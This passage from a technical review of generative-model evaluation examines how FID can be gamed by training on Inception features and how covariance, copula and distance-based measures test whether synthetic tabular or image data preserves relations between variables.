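They used this loss for post-training, a second round of training for a generator that already works. They mainly tested it on pMF-B, a small one-step model with a FID of 3.31. Using statistics from the current batch alone raised its FID to 3.84. Using a queue of 50,000 images instead lowered it to 0.89, and using the moving average lowered it to 0.81. Training larger models for longer gave a FID of 0.72. Yang and colleagues also ran JiT-L, which normally needs many passes, with only one. Its FID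 was 291.59, and post-training on Inception features lowered it to 0.77.

Samples from the pMF-B model with a FID of 0.81 look better than those from the original, so the training improved the images as well as the score. Yang and colleagues got even better samples by training pMF-B on DINOv2, MAE and SigLIP2 features instead. MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and SigLIP2, like CLIP, learned to match images to text. These versions had better object structure, although their FIDs were between 4.89 and 7.71, worse than before post-training.

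The evidence for better structure is sample images. The preference study compared original models with versions trained on three networks together, so it doesn't show whether raters would prefer the SigLIP2 version to the Inception version.

### A ratio over six feature networks

To compare models across several feature spaces, Yang and colleagues had to put the distances on a common scale. Validation images have a Fréchet distance of 1.68 with Inception features, 14.19 with DINOv2 and 0.60 with SigLIP2. For each feature network φ, they therefore divide by the validation images' own distance:

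ratio_φ = FD_φ(generated, training) / FD_φ(validation, training).

The six-network ratio, called FDr⁶, is the plain average of the ratios for Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. Validation images score exactly 1. For pMF-H, the distance with DINOv2 features is 76.97, so its DINOv2 ratio is 76.97/14.19 ≈ 5.4.

The Fréchet distance is a squared distance, so a ratio of 2 means about 1.4 times as far from the training set as the validation images, and a ratio of 4 means twice as far. Yang and colleagues interpret a ratio of 2 as "twice as far", which overstates the difference.

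The table shows pMF-B's scores after post-training on different features. Lower is better in every column. None of these versions used CLIP in training, so the CLIP column is an independent check.

| Features used in post-training | FID | CLIP ratio | Six-network ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
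| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Among the five models trained on a single network, ranking by CLIP ratio reverses the ranking by FID. The SigLIP2 version may look better than it is because CLIP and SigLIP2 are similar networks, but that doesn't explain why training on MAE also gave a much better CLIP ratio than training on Inception. The two scores don't have to conflict, since the model trained on three networks has a good FID and the best CLIP ratio.

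A few networks can dominate an average of ratios. For the original pMF-B, SigLIP2 and CLIP make up about two thirds of the total and Inception about 2%, so the average depends mostly on two networks trained with text. The six separate ratios are more informative. *FeaTok* (Zhang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) uses the average as its main measure of image quality but also reports the separate ratios. In its results, RAR-XXL with guidance has an Inception ratio of 0.88, which is better than real photographs, but a CLIP ratio of 40.48 and an average of 15.07.

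The separate ratios also show a problem with the best six-network ratio in Yang and colleagues' comparison, 1.89 for pMF-H trained with SigLIP2, Inception and MAE. Those three networks are half of the six used to compute the ratio. The model scores better than photographs on Inception (0.46), ConvNeXt (0.57) and MAE (0.35), but its ratio on CLIP is 5.77. Yang and colleagues don't present the measure as a replacement for human judgment. They point out that it depends on which networks are included and, like FID, uses only means and covariances.

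### Over-optimising fixed features

For some models, training on Inception features lowers FID but makes the images worse by other measures. Post-training JiT-H this way improved its FID from 1.97 to 0.72, but its six-network ratio worsened from 7.66 to 10.18. The post-training also cut the model from many passes to one, which could reduce quality by itself. However, a one-pass version trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE reached a ratio of 2.65, so the cut in passes isn't the main reason for the worse ratio.

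Vashist and colleagues used DINOv2 features to compare the original JiT-H with the Inception-trained version. The Inception-trained version did worse on all three measures, with a higher FD-DINOv2 (124.22 versus 79.93), lower precision (0.21 versus 0.27) and lower recall (0.33 versus 0.40). In Yang and colleagues' evaluation, however, it had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.68, compared with 0.75 and 0.66 for validation photographs. Someone relying on FID, precision and recall from that evaluation would have concluded that the model was at least as good as real images.

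The same training helped pMF-H, whose FD-DINOv2 fell from 111.19 to 68.44. So optimising FID isn't always harmful, but you can't tell from the FID alone which case applies, since both models ended at 0.72.

Yang and colleagues also trained pMF-B to improve its Inception-based scores, including the Inception Score, using a learning rate 100 times the usual one. Its Inception Score reached 660, compared with 232 for validation photographs, and its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. But the images had unnatural colours and obvious artifacts, and the six-network ratio rose to 50.66.

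Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, call this problem Fréchet hacking and demonstrate it in two more ways. First, they left pMF-B unchanged and found a single noise pattern that lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56 when added to all its images, although the noise is plainly visible. Second, they followed JiT-B while it trained on Inception features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4%, but the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%.

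Their explanation is that a fixed feature network always misses the same errors, so a generator that trains against it long enough has no reason to correct them. Their remedy is to add a feature network that keeps changing. The training alternates between two steps:

1. The generator updates its weights to reduce the Fréchet distance in the fixed networks and in the changing one.
2. The changing network updates its weights to increase the distance between real and generated features.

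This resembles a GAN, except that the second network produces features to compare instead of a score for each image. It could increase the Fréchet distance just by enlarging its features, because multiplying them all by c multiplies the distance by c². Gao and colleagues prevent this by whitening, which shifts and rescales the features so that those of the real images have mean 0 and the identity matrix as their covariance. Without whitening, JiT-B's FID rose to 10.69 and its images degraded badly.

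To test the remedy, they averaged the ratios for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which were not used in training, and compared the result with that of post-training on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE alone.

| Model | Fixed networks: FID | Fixed networks: held-out ratio | With the changing network: FID | With the changing network: held-out ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 1.00 | 8.45 | 0.79 | 6.03 |
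| JiT-L | 0.77 | 5.46 | 0.73 | 3.20 |
| JiT-H | 0.75 | 4.44 | 0.72 | 2.93 |
| pMF-L | 0.78 | 2.72 | 0.77 | 2.57 |
| pMF-H | 0.77 | 2.69 | 0.74 | 2.50 |

The gain is large for JiT and small for pMF. Extra computing time doesn't explain the gain. When JiT-B trained on the fixed networks for as long as the new method takes, its held-out ratio was 8.63, slightly worse than before, and its FID rose to 1.71. Adding the extra network but freezing its weights gave a held-out ratio of 8.71.

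The changing network worked best when it started as a copy of Inception. This is consistent with the evidence against Inception, because the copy can learn to detect errors that the original misses. Gao and colleagues also suggest that SigLIP2 and MAE, which divide an image into patches, are less sensitive to fine texture and small defects.

The held-out ratio is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the networks used in training. But it is computed from Fréchet distances, so errors that leave the mean and covariance unchanged in all three networks would not affect it. Anyone judging a new generator should first find out which feature networks its training used, including any inside a discriminator or a loss, and then rely on scores from other networks.

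### Current generators that FID puts in the wrong order

FID and other measures also disagree about models that weren't trained on the Fréchet distance. Vashist and colleagues scored about 30 ImageNet generators, using 100,000 images for each. The table shows three pairs of models with similar FIDs. The Chamfer scores are the average distance from each image to the nearest image in the other set, measured with DINOv2 features and multiplied by 100. Lower is better in every column.

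| Model | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting-L | 1.24 | 213.14 | 68.96 | 57.05 |
| iMF-XL/2 | 1.48 | 138.65 | 61.67 | 54.47 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 318.00 | 76.17 | 62.56 |
| DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | 1.92 | 108.55 | 58.00 | 53.91 |
| IMM, 8 steps | 1.69 | 128.80 | 63.62 | 54.89 |
| JiT-H/16 | 1.65 | 79.93 | 56.58 | 52.65 |

Drifting-L has the better FID but is worse than iMF-XL/2 on everything else, including precision and recall. Chance doesn't explain the 0.24 gap in FID, since each model's FID varied by only about 0.01 when Vashist and colleagues sampled new images.

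The other measures in this table all use DINOv2, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Yang and colleagues compared the first pair using more feature networks. Drifting-L again had the better FID, 1.53 against 1.82, but iMF-XL had the better ratio in all five other networks.

StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 differ by only 0.17 in FID, but StyleGAN-XL's FD-DINOv2 is almost three times as high. This fits the bias towards GANs that Stein and colleagues found in FID. With only 50 steps, DiT-XL/2 has an FID of 3.36, which is 1.27 points worse than StyleGAN-XL's, but its FD-DINOv2 (168.70) and both its Chamfer scores (62.20 and 54.82) are still much better.

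Changing the feature network doesn't settle every comparison. Priming-L, a one-step generator, beats the 250-step DiT-XL/2 on FID (0.93 against 1.92) and FD-DINOv2 (88.12 against 108.55). DiT-XL/2 is better on Chamfer-Fidelity (58.00 against 60.66) and very slightly better on Chamfer-Coverage (53.91 against 54.09). Vashist and colleagues take this as a failure of FD-DINOv2, but they proposed the Chamfer distance themselves and have no human ratings for the pair, so it is safer to call the comparison undecided.

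### What a difference in FID still means

Defenders of FID usually say that it works for tracking one model's development and for catching serious failures. The results within model families mostly support the first claim.

| Model | Change | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Chamfer-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | 50, 125, 250 steps | 3.36, 2.07, 1.92 | 168.70, 120.10, 108.55 | 62.20, 58.88, 58.00 |
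| IMM | 1, 2, 4, 8 steps | 8.11, 3.67, 2.19, 1.69 | 384.37, 230.07, 163.24, 128.80 | 80.50, 72.10, 67.01, 63.62 |
| iMF | four sizes, small to large | 3.17, 2.09, 1.58, 1.48 | 295.71, 207.64, 153.50, 138.65 | 69.63, 65.84, 62.69, 61.67 |

All three measures improve at every step. There are exceptions elsewhere. In the study by Jayasumana and colleagues, raters rarely preferred the early-stopped version of Muse, although it had the better FID. The defence also fails completely when Inception features are used in training, as the JiT-B run showed.

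FID detects serious failures, such as JiT-L after one pass, which scores 291.59. But a moderately high score doesn't prove that a model is bad, as the SigLIP2-trained version of pMF-B shows at 7.71. The stress test also shows that images can still have visible damage when the score is near 2.

How large a FID gap must be to matter depends on what is being compared. For two versions of the same model, each trained once and without Inception features, the seed variation that Dufour and colleagues measured suggests ignoring gaps below about 4%. At a FID of 1.5, that is 0.06, if the percentage still holds at such low scores. A larger gap probably reflects a real change, usually in the right direction.

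For models with different architectures or training methods, passing that threshold isn't enough. Drifting-L leads iMF-XL/2 by 16%, and StyleGAN-XL leads the 50-step DiT-XL/2 by 38%, but the other measures contradict both results. At FIDs between about 1 and 3, even a gap of more than a point doesn't show which of two such models is better. With 50,000 images, FID can't measure progress below about 0.8, because real training photographs score no better.

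## Measuring whether relations between variables are preserved

Every score so far depends on what a feature network encodes. An evaluator doesn't need such a network for a table of gene measurements or bank customers, because its columns are already the variables an analyst cares about. Images don't require one either once someone has recorded attributes such as age or glasses for each image. In both cases, the evaluator can directly compare how these variables depend on each other in the real and generated data.

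### Why matching every column is not enough

No check on single columns can detect the reversed correlation from the earlier examples, however many rows there are, but it changes a regression slope from 0.8 to −0.8.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring the Dependency Gap*, tested a more extreme case by filling each column of a new table with independent draws from the matching real column, which keeps the marginal distributions and destroys every relation. A popular detection score trains a logistic regression to tell real rows from generated ones, and a score of 1 means the regression can only guess. These tables scored between 0.978 and 0.998 on four data sets. Logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each column, so it can't detect combinations of values that never occur together in real data.

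Such a table is nearly useless for some purposes. Using Adult, a table of US census records, Zhang trained classifiers to identify people in the rarer income group. The classifiers' F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.71 after training on real rows and 0.10 after training on the table of independent columns.

Researchers who explore generated data may also find relations that don't hold in the real data. *What Fidelity Metrics Miss* (Inoue and Yasutake, 2026) describes a Japanese platform that gives researchers synthetic school records and checks their findings against the real ones on request. In a pilot with 25 requests, the real data confirmed 36% of the findings on average. The platform had judged its synthetic datasets by summary statistics of single variables, but datasets with similar scores had very different confirmation rates.

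### Covariance divergence

Riasat proposes comparing the covariance matrices of the data variables. Write Σ_P for the real matrix and Σ_Q for the generated one. The covariance divergence is

D = ‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖_F,

where F stands for the Frobenius norm: subtract one matrix from the other, square every entry of the result, add the squares and take the square root. For correlations of 0.8 and −0.8 with unit variances, the two off-diagonal entries differ by 1.6 each, so D = √(1.6² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.26. The Fréchet distance also has a covariance term, but FID computes it on Inception features.

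D depends on the units. If someone converts both variables from centimetres to millimetres, every covariance grows by a factor of 100, and so does D. In a table with income in dollars and age in years, income would determine almost the whole result. The remedy is to use the correlation matrices C_P and C_Q instead:

D_corr = ‖C_P − C_Q‖_F.

The correlation form is better when the variables have different units. The covariance form suits cases where the variables share a unit and the downstream task depends on their variances as well as their correlations. D_corr stays at 0 if a generator halves every value, so anyone who uses the correlation form should check the variances separately.

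Both forms add up errors over all pairs, which can hide where the errors are. With 100 genes there are 4,950 pairs. Reversing a single correlation from 0.8 to −0.8 gives D_corr = 2.26, and so does an error of 0.023 in every pair. A generator with the first error would mislead anyone studying those two genes, while one with the second might be good enough for most purposes. The evaluator should also look at the matrix of differences, or at least at its largest entries.

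### From covariance error to slope error

For a regression with one predictor, Riasat derives exactly how the divergence affects the slope. Take variables X and Y with mean 0. The least-squares slope b minimises the average of (Y − bX)², which is

E[Y²] − 2b E[XY] + b² E[X²].

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[XY] / E[X²] = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X).

Now suppose that the real and generated variances are equal and that the covariances differ by c. The slopes then differ by |c| / Var(X). The difference between the two covariance matrices has zeros on the diagonal and c in the two other places, so D = √(c² + c²) = √2 |c|. Therefore

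slope error = D / (√2 Var(X)).

If the generator makes the variables independent instead of giving them a correlation of 0.8, D is √2 × 0.8 ≈ 1.13 and the slope error is 1.13/√2 = 0.8. An analyst using the generated data would find no relation between them.

The formula requires equal variances. Suppose Cov(X, Y) is 0.5 in both data sets, but X has variance 1 in the real data and 0.5 in the generated data. The slopes are 0.5 and 1, so the error is 0.5. D is also 0.5, so the formula would give an error of only 0.35.

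With several predictors, a tiny divergence can change the regression coefficients far more. Suppose two predictors with variance 1 have a correlation of 0.95, and each has a covariance of 0.5 with the outcome. Both coefficients are then 0.26. If the generator changes the two covariances with the outcome to 0.55 and 0.45, D is only 0.1, but the coefficients become 1.26 and −0.74. Because the predictors are nearly identical, the regression magnifies small differences in their covariances with the outcome. If the downstream task is a regression with correlated predictors, running that regression on both data sets is safer than relying on D.

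### Principal components and the eigengap

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises many correlated variables along a few directions. The first component is the direction in which the data varies most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along them. If a generator's output has different principal directions from the real data, an analyst who computes components from that output will summarise real patients along the wrong axes.

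An eigenvector of the covariance matrix turns more easily when the eigengap, the difference between two successive eigenvalues, is small. With variances of 3 and 1 along its two axes, a cloud of points is clearly elongated and its long axis is easy to find. With variances of 2.01 and 2, the cloud is almost round, so a small change in the covariance can turn the long axis by a large angle.

The Davis–Kahan theorem makes this precise. Let θ be the angle between the first real and the first generated component, and let γ = λ₁ − λ₂ be the eigengap of the real data. Then

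sin θ ≤ 2D / γ.

A sine of 0 means the directions agree, and a sine of 1 means they are at right angles. If the analysis keeps the first r components, γ is the gap between λ_r and λ_(r+1), and θ is the largest angle between the two r-dimensional spaces. The gaps among the first r eigenvalues don't matter, because mixing those components leaves the space they span unchanged.

This form of the theorem comes from Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*. The original uses gaps between the eigenvalues of one matrix and those of the other. This form needs only the eigengap of the reference matrix, but it adds the factor of 2 to the bound.

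Riasat's example has two uncorrelated variables with variances 3 and 1, and a generator that keeps the variances but adds a covariance of 0.5.

- The divergence is √2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71 and the eigengap is 2, so the bound on sin θ is 2 × 0.71/2 = 0.71.
- The exact angle follows from tan 2θ = 2 × 0.5/(3 − 1) = 0.5, which gives θ ≈ 13.3° and sin θ ≈ 0.23.

The bound here is three times the true value, although Riasat calls it nearly tight. Yu and colleagues also allow D to be replaced with the operator norm, which for a symmetric matrix is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. For the matrix of differences in this example, that norm is 0.5, which lowers the bound to 0.5. The original theorem gives a tighter bound of 0.24, which is 0.5 divided by the distance between the first real eigenvalue, 3, and the second generated one, 0.88.

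An evaluator who has both covariance matrices can compute the angle directly with a few lines of code, without using the bound. The bound is more useful for planning, since it gives a divergence small enough to keep the angle within a chosen limit, whatever form the error takes. To guarantee a sine of at most 0.2 (an angle of about 12°), D must be no more than a tenth of the eigengap.

### Why the threshold is 0.5 and not 1

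Riasat recommends treating a generator as stable for PCA if D/γ is below 1, but that threshold is too high. No sine exceeds 1, so the bound 2D/γ is informative only when it is below 1, which requires D/γ to be below 0.5. One generator in Riasat's results has a ratio of 0.64 and counts as stable under the proposed threshold, even though its bound is 1.28.

Ratios between 0.5 and 1 are also dangerous in practice. Suppose the real correlation is 0.8 and the generated one is −0.01, with unit variances in both sets. The real eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, so the eigengap is 1.6. D is √2 × 0.81 ≈ 1.15, and the ratio is 0.72. In the real data, the first component is the direction in which both variables rise together, but in the generated data it is the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The component has turned by 90 degrees, yet the ratio is still below the threshold of 1. Yu and colleagues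 use a similar construction to show that the constant 2 in the operator-norm version cannot be improved.

Riasat considers almost the same case, with a generated correlation of exactly 0. The worst possible angle there is 90°, not the 45° Riasat gives, because when two uncorrelated variables have equal variances, every direction is equally good as a first component, including the one at right angles to the real one.

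When the ratio is above 0.5, the bound gives no information about whether the components are right, and the evaluator has to compute the angle. For example, if the real variances are 3 and 1 and the generator doubles both, D is √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16 and the ratio is 1.58, even though the directions are exactly right.

### Equal correlation, different extremes

Covariance describes the relation between two variables with a single number. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* calls linear correlation a natural measure of dependence for elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution. Data from other distributions can have the same correlation and still behave very differently, especially at extreme values.

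A copula describes how variables depend on each other, separately from their marginal distributions. Replacing each value with its rank within its column, scaled to run from 0 to 1, gives every column a uniform distribution. The joint distribution of these scaled ranks is the copula. For continuous variables, the copula and the marginal distributions together determine the joint distribution.

Two common copulas show what covariance can miss. To produce a pair of values from a t copula with ν degrees of freedom,

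1. draw two normal values with correlation ρ;
2. multiply both by the same random factor √(ν/S), where S follows a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom;
3. convert each result to its rank from 0 to 1.

The shared factor is occasionally very large, which pushes both values far from the centre at once. *The t Copula and Related Copulas* (Demarta and McNeil, 2005) builds more flexible versions of this construction. Leaving out the second step gives the Gaussian copula. In either case, a fourth step can turn the ranks into standard normal values, so that the marginal distributions are identical.

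Take ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4, and compare the two copulas on two measures.

| | Gaussian copula | t copula |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal distributions | standard normal | standard normal |
| Kendall correlation | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Tail dependence | 0 | 0.25 |

The Kendall correlation, or Kendall's τ, uses only the order of the values. Pick two rows at random. τ is the probability that the row with the larger X also has the larger Y, minus the probability that it has the smaller Y. The lecture notes *Tail dependence (contd.) and rank correlation of elliptical copulas* (2020) give the formula for both copulas,

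τ = (2/π) arcsin ρ,

and arcsin 0.5 is π/6, so τ = 1/3. The degrees of freedom don't appear in it.

Tail dependence is about extremes. Take the rows in which X is among its highest 1%, and find the share of them in which Y is also among its highest 1%. Then repeat this with 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. The limit of that share is the tail dependence λ. For the Gaussian copula it is 0 whenever ρ is below 1. For the t copula,

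λ = 2 P( T > √( (ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) ) ),

where T follows a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. Here the square root is 1.29 and the probability is 0.127, so λ ≈ 0.25. If the variables are the losses of two insurance lines, an extreme loss in one comes with an extreme loss in the other about a quarter of the time. An insurer who relied on data from a Gaussian generator would badly underestimate that risk.

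The covariance divergence between the two copulas is small but not 0. Riasat points out that ρ is a parameter of the copula, and that the ordinary correlation after converting to normal values generally differs from ρ. A slightly different ρ for the t copula would make the covariances equal and leave the tail dependence almost unchanged.

Even uncorrelated variables can take extreme values together. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* notes that the tail dependence coefficient λ is positive for the t distribution whenever ρ is above −1. At ρ = 0 and ν = 4 degrees of freedom, λ is about 0.08, although the correlation and Kendall's τ are both 0.

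Tail dependence is hard to estimate because extreme rows are rare. In a table of 10,000 rows, only 100 are in the top 1% of one column. If 25 of those are also in the top 1% of the other, the share is 0.25, with a margin of error of about ±0.08. Comparing the real and generated shares at the same fixed level, such as the top 5%, is more practical than estimating the limit.

### Relations without correlation

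*Diffusion and Flow-based Copulas* (2025) compares real and generated data by the Frobenius distance between their matrices of Kendall correlations, and also uses FID for images. Kendall correlations depend only on ranks, so this distance is robust to outliers and to changes of scale such as taking logarithms. But Kendall's τ, like covariance, can miss relations that change direction. If X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y = X², then X completely determines Y, yet their covariance and Kendall's τ are both 0.

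Distance covariance detects such relations. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2008) shows that its standardised form, distance correlation, is zero only if the variables are independent, provided that they have finite means. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of rows in X.
2. From each distance, subtract the averages of its row and its column in the distance matrix, then add the overall average. Call the result A.
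3. Do the same for Y to get B.
4. Multiply A and B entry by entry and average the products. This gives the squared distance covariance.

Distance correlation is the square root of the ratio of the squared distance covariance to √(v_X v_Y), where v_X and v_Y are the squared distance covariances of X with itself and Y with itself. It lies between 0 and 1. For Y = X² in the example, the squared distance covariance is 8/81 and the distance correlation is 0.56.

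*Brownian distance covariance* (2010) describes distance covariance as a distance between the characteristic function (a Fourier transform) of two variables' joint distribution and the product of their individual characteristic functions. In simulations, tests based on it detected non-monotone relations more often than rank-based tests did. Both variables can be vectors, so it can measure, for example, how strongly a set of image features depends on a patient's age.

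The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) works in much the same way but uses a kernel's similarities instead of distances. It equals the squared MMD, the kernel distance behind CMMD, between the data and a version in which the two variables are independent. Chatterjee's rank correlation instead measures how nearly one variable is a function of the other. *Chatterjee's rank correlation under Student-t dependence* (2026) shows that it is above 0 for every t copula, even when ρ = 0.

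All of these measure the strength of the dependence within one data set, not its direction. The distance correlation is the same for ρ = 0.8 and ρ = −0.8, so an evaluator who compares only these values would miss the reversed slope that covariance divergence detects. Evaluators should use them together with a signed measure.

Another method compares the two copulas directly, by converting every column to ranks within each data set and computing the MMD between the two sets of ranks. With a Gaussian kernel, this comparison is sensitive to reversed signs, curved relations and differences in the tails, though rare extremes may contribute too little to be detected in a small sample. Riasat objects that kernel and distance measures provide no bound on the damage to a regression or a PCA. A value of 0.02, for example, is hard to interpret without a comparison.

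### Relations among three or more variables

Measures that compare pairs of columns can miss a relation among three. Let A and B be independent fair coin flips, and let C be 1 if exactly one of them is heads and 0 otherwise. Any two of the variables are independent, but together they determine the third. A generator that draws all three independently, each with the correct probabilities, matches the real data on every pairwise measure, including distance correlation, but loses this relation.

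Zhang's remedy is a stronger classifier, boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees of yes-or-no questions and can use combinations of columns that logistic regression can't. Zhang measures how well they separate real rows from generated ones by the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random real row above a random generated one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. To measure how much of the separation comes from relations between columns, Zhang shuffles every column separately in both data sets and trains the classifier again. The shuffled sets can differ only in their marginal distributions, so the drop in AUC is the part due to dependence.

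The table shows results for TabbyFlow, a recent generator of tabular data, on four data sets. The "independent" columns are for data with no relations between variables, and the "real" columns are for a fresh sample of real rows.

| Data set | AUC, independent | AUC, TabbyFlow | AUC, real | TabbyFlow's dependence part | F1, independent | F1, TabbyFlow | F1, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
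| Adult | 0.991 | 0.607 | 0.503 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Default | 1.000 | 0.613 | 0.506 | 0.077 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Bank | 0.956 | 0.562 | 0.504 | 0.038 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Magic | 0.995 | 0.551 | 0.508 | 0.025 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The boosted trees distinguish the tables of independent columns from real data almost perfectly, whereas logistic regression did no better than chance. They also detect a small but consistent error in the relations between variables in TabbyFlow's data. The measured size of that error depends on the strength of the classifier, so it is meaningful only when compared with the values for independent columns and real rows.

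A small error of this kind may not matter for the downstream task. The dependence part is largest on Default, but the F1 score there is only 0.015 below that of real data. When Zhang shrank TabbyFlow to an eighth of its width on Adult, the dependence part doubled to 0.099 and F1 didn't change. Destroying the relations in these tables ruined the classifier, but moderate errors did no visible harm. Other uses, such as estimating regression coefficients, may require more accurate relations than finding a rare class does.

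The same experiment suggests that generators learn relations last. Going from half width to full width still improved the dependence between variables after the marginal distributions had stopped improving. Someone who enlarges a model only until the distribution of each column looks right may therefore stop too early.

### How much data a covariance estimate needs

Like FID, D counts sampling error as a difference, so it is above zero even for two samples of real data. For d independent standard normal variables and n rows in each set, the average of D² is about

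2d(d + 1)/n.

Riasat's guideline is to use about five rows per variable. With 50 variables and 250 rows, the formula gives a D of about 4.5 even for a perfect generator. Reversing one correlation of 0.8 produces a D of only 2.26 on its own, so the noise would hide it. Reducing the noise to 1 takes about 5,100 rows in each set. Five rows per variable may be enough to detect that a generator has lost all relations, but not that it has got one wrong.

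*Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?* (2026), a benchmark of generators for small tables, reports the distance between correlation matrices for 200 rows of the Adult dataset. A sample of real rows scored 1.46, and independent columns, which have no relations between them, scored 2.87. CTGAN, a GAN for tables, scored 2.95, no better than independent columns. A score of 2 would be closer to the real sample's score than to that of independent columns, even though it would look poor without these baselines.

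The lower reference point matters as much, because some tables have few relations to preserve. On a group of small, mostly categorical tables, *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) found that independent columns scored 0.94 on wNMIS, a pairwise dependence measure for which higher is better. A score of 0.95 on such tables is therefore very little evidence that a generator preserves relations between columns.

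Shrinkage reduces the noise when rows are scarce. The Ledoit–Wolf method, which Riasat recommends when there are far more variables than rows, replaces the estimated matrix S with

(1 − a) S + a m I,

where m is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and the weight a, between 0 and 1, comes from the data. This pulls every covariance towards zero, and pulls harder when there are fewer rows. If the real set is small and the generated set is large, shrinkage can create a difference that isn't there. With a true correlation of 0.8 and a = 0.3 for the real data only, the real estimate drops to 0.56 while the generated one stays at 0.8, and a perfect generator gets a D of 0.34. Using the same number of rows and the same a for both sets avoids this.

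The bootstrap, a common way to get error bars, is unreliable for small divergences. It resamples the rows with replacement and recomputes D each time. Each resampling adds sampling error to the error already in the data, and both errors inflate D. In one of Riasat's tests, the measured D was 0.25, but the 95% bootstrap interval ran from 0.33 to 0.56. This happened despite 60,000 rows for 50 variables, because the true divergence was close to zero, where the added sampling error dominates.

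### Permutation tests

A permutation test shows whether a divergence is larger than chance would produce, without any formula for the noise:

1. Compute D between the real and generated rows.
2. Mix all rows together, divide them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and compute D again.
3. Repeat the second step, say, 999 times.
4. Count how many of the random divisions gave a D at least as large as the original. Add 1 to that count and divide by 1,000 to get the p-value.

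The random divisions have the same number of rows and variables as the original comparison, so the test accounts for both. It works equally well with distance measures or the MMD. But a low p-value may come from a difference in the marginal distributions. Converting each column to ranks within its own data set first largely removes that possibility, but makes the p-value approximate.

Shuffling the columns within one data set instead tests whether its variables are related at all. Inoue and Yasutake did this with weekly study times for four yearly cohorts of about 120 pupils. For each week, they linked pupils with similar habits and counted the separate groups, then compared the counts over the term with those from 200 shuffled versions. All four real cohorts differed clearly from their shuffled versions, but three of the four synthetic cohorts did not.

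A synthetic data set can pass this test and still have the wrong relations. The synthetic cohort for 2025 passed, but its number of groups varied 3.4 times less over the term than the real cohort's. Inoue and Yasutake also report that they first mistakenly chose the cut-off for "similar habits" separately for each data set, and that one of their contrasts reversed when they used the same cut-off for both. Choosing a kernel's width separately for each data set carries the same risk.

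With enough rows, even a trivial error becomes statistically significant, so every generator eventually fails a test of exact equality. *Detecting practically significant dependencies in metric spaces via distance correlations* (2024) addresses the same problem in independence testing by checking whether the distance correlation exceeds a chosen threshold instead of whether it is exactly zero. An evaluator can similarly set a threshold for D based on the error that the downstream task can tolerate. If a slope error of 0.05 is acceptable and X has variance 1, the threshold for that pair of variables is √2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.07, provided that the variances match.

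## A test in which FID and covariance rank two generators in opposite order

Riasat also tried covariance divergence on real data. The most striking result comes from comparing two image generators on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 greyscale pictures of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels. One generator has a much better FID, but the other has a much better covariance divergence.

### The two generators

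One generator is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a short list of numbers z, the latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. The encoder doesn't give a single code. It gives a Gaussian distribution q(z|x) of plausible codes for the image, called the posterior. As Sorrenson, Olischläger and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Diagonal Covariance*, explain, training minimises

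loss(x) = average of −log p(x|z) over codes z from q(z|x) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ).

The first term is large when the decoder rebuilds the image badly. The second keeps the codes close to the prior p(z), usually a standard normal distribution with independent latent variables. The program generates a new image by drawing a code from the prior and decoding it, without using the encoder.

Most VAEs use a diagonal posterior, which means that q(z|x) has a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for each latent variable but no covariances. The reason is convenience, because the second term of the loss then becomes a simple sum over the latent variables:

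KL = ½ Σⱼ ( μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ² ).

Riasat trained a VAE of this kind for 30 passes through the data.

The other generator needs no training. Riasat computed the first 50 principal components of the pixel values, which account for 86.3% of the variance, and fitted a Gaussian to the real images' coordinates along them. Each sample from this Gaussian is a list of 50 numbers. Multiplying each component by its number, summing the results and adding the average image produces a picture.

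Riasat drew 60,000 samples from each generator and compared them with the real images in the 50 coordinates. The FIDs use 10,000 images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance in the table is the largest gap between the real and generated cumulative distributions of one variable, so it compares only marginal distributions. Lower values are better in every row.

| Measure | VAE | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
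| FID | 72.02 | 192.39 |
| Covariance divergence D | 4.92 | 0.25 |
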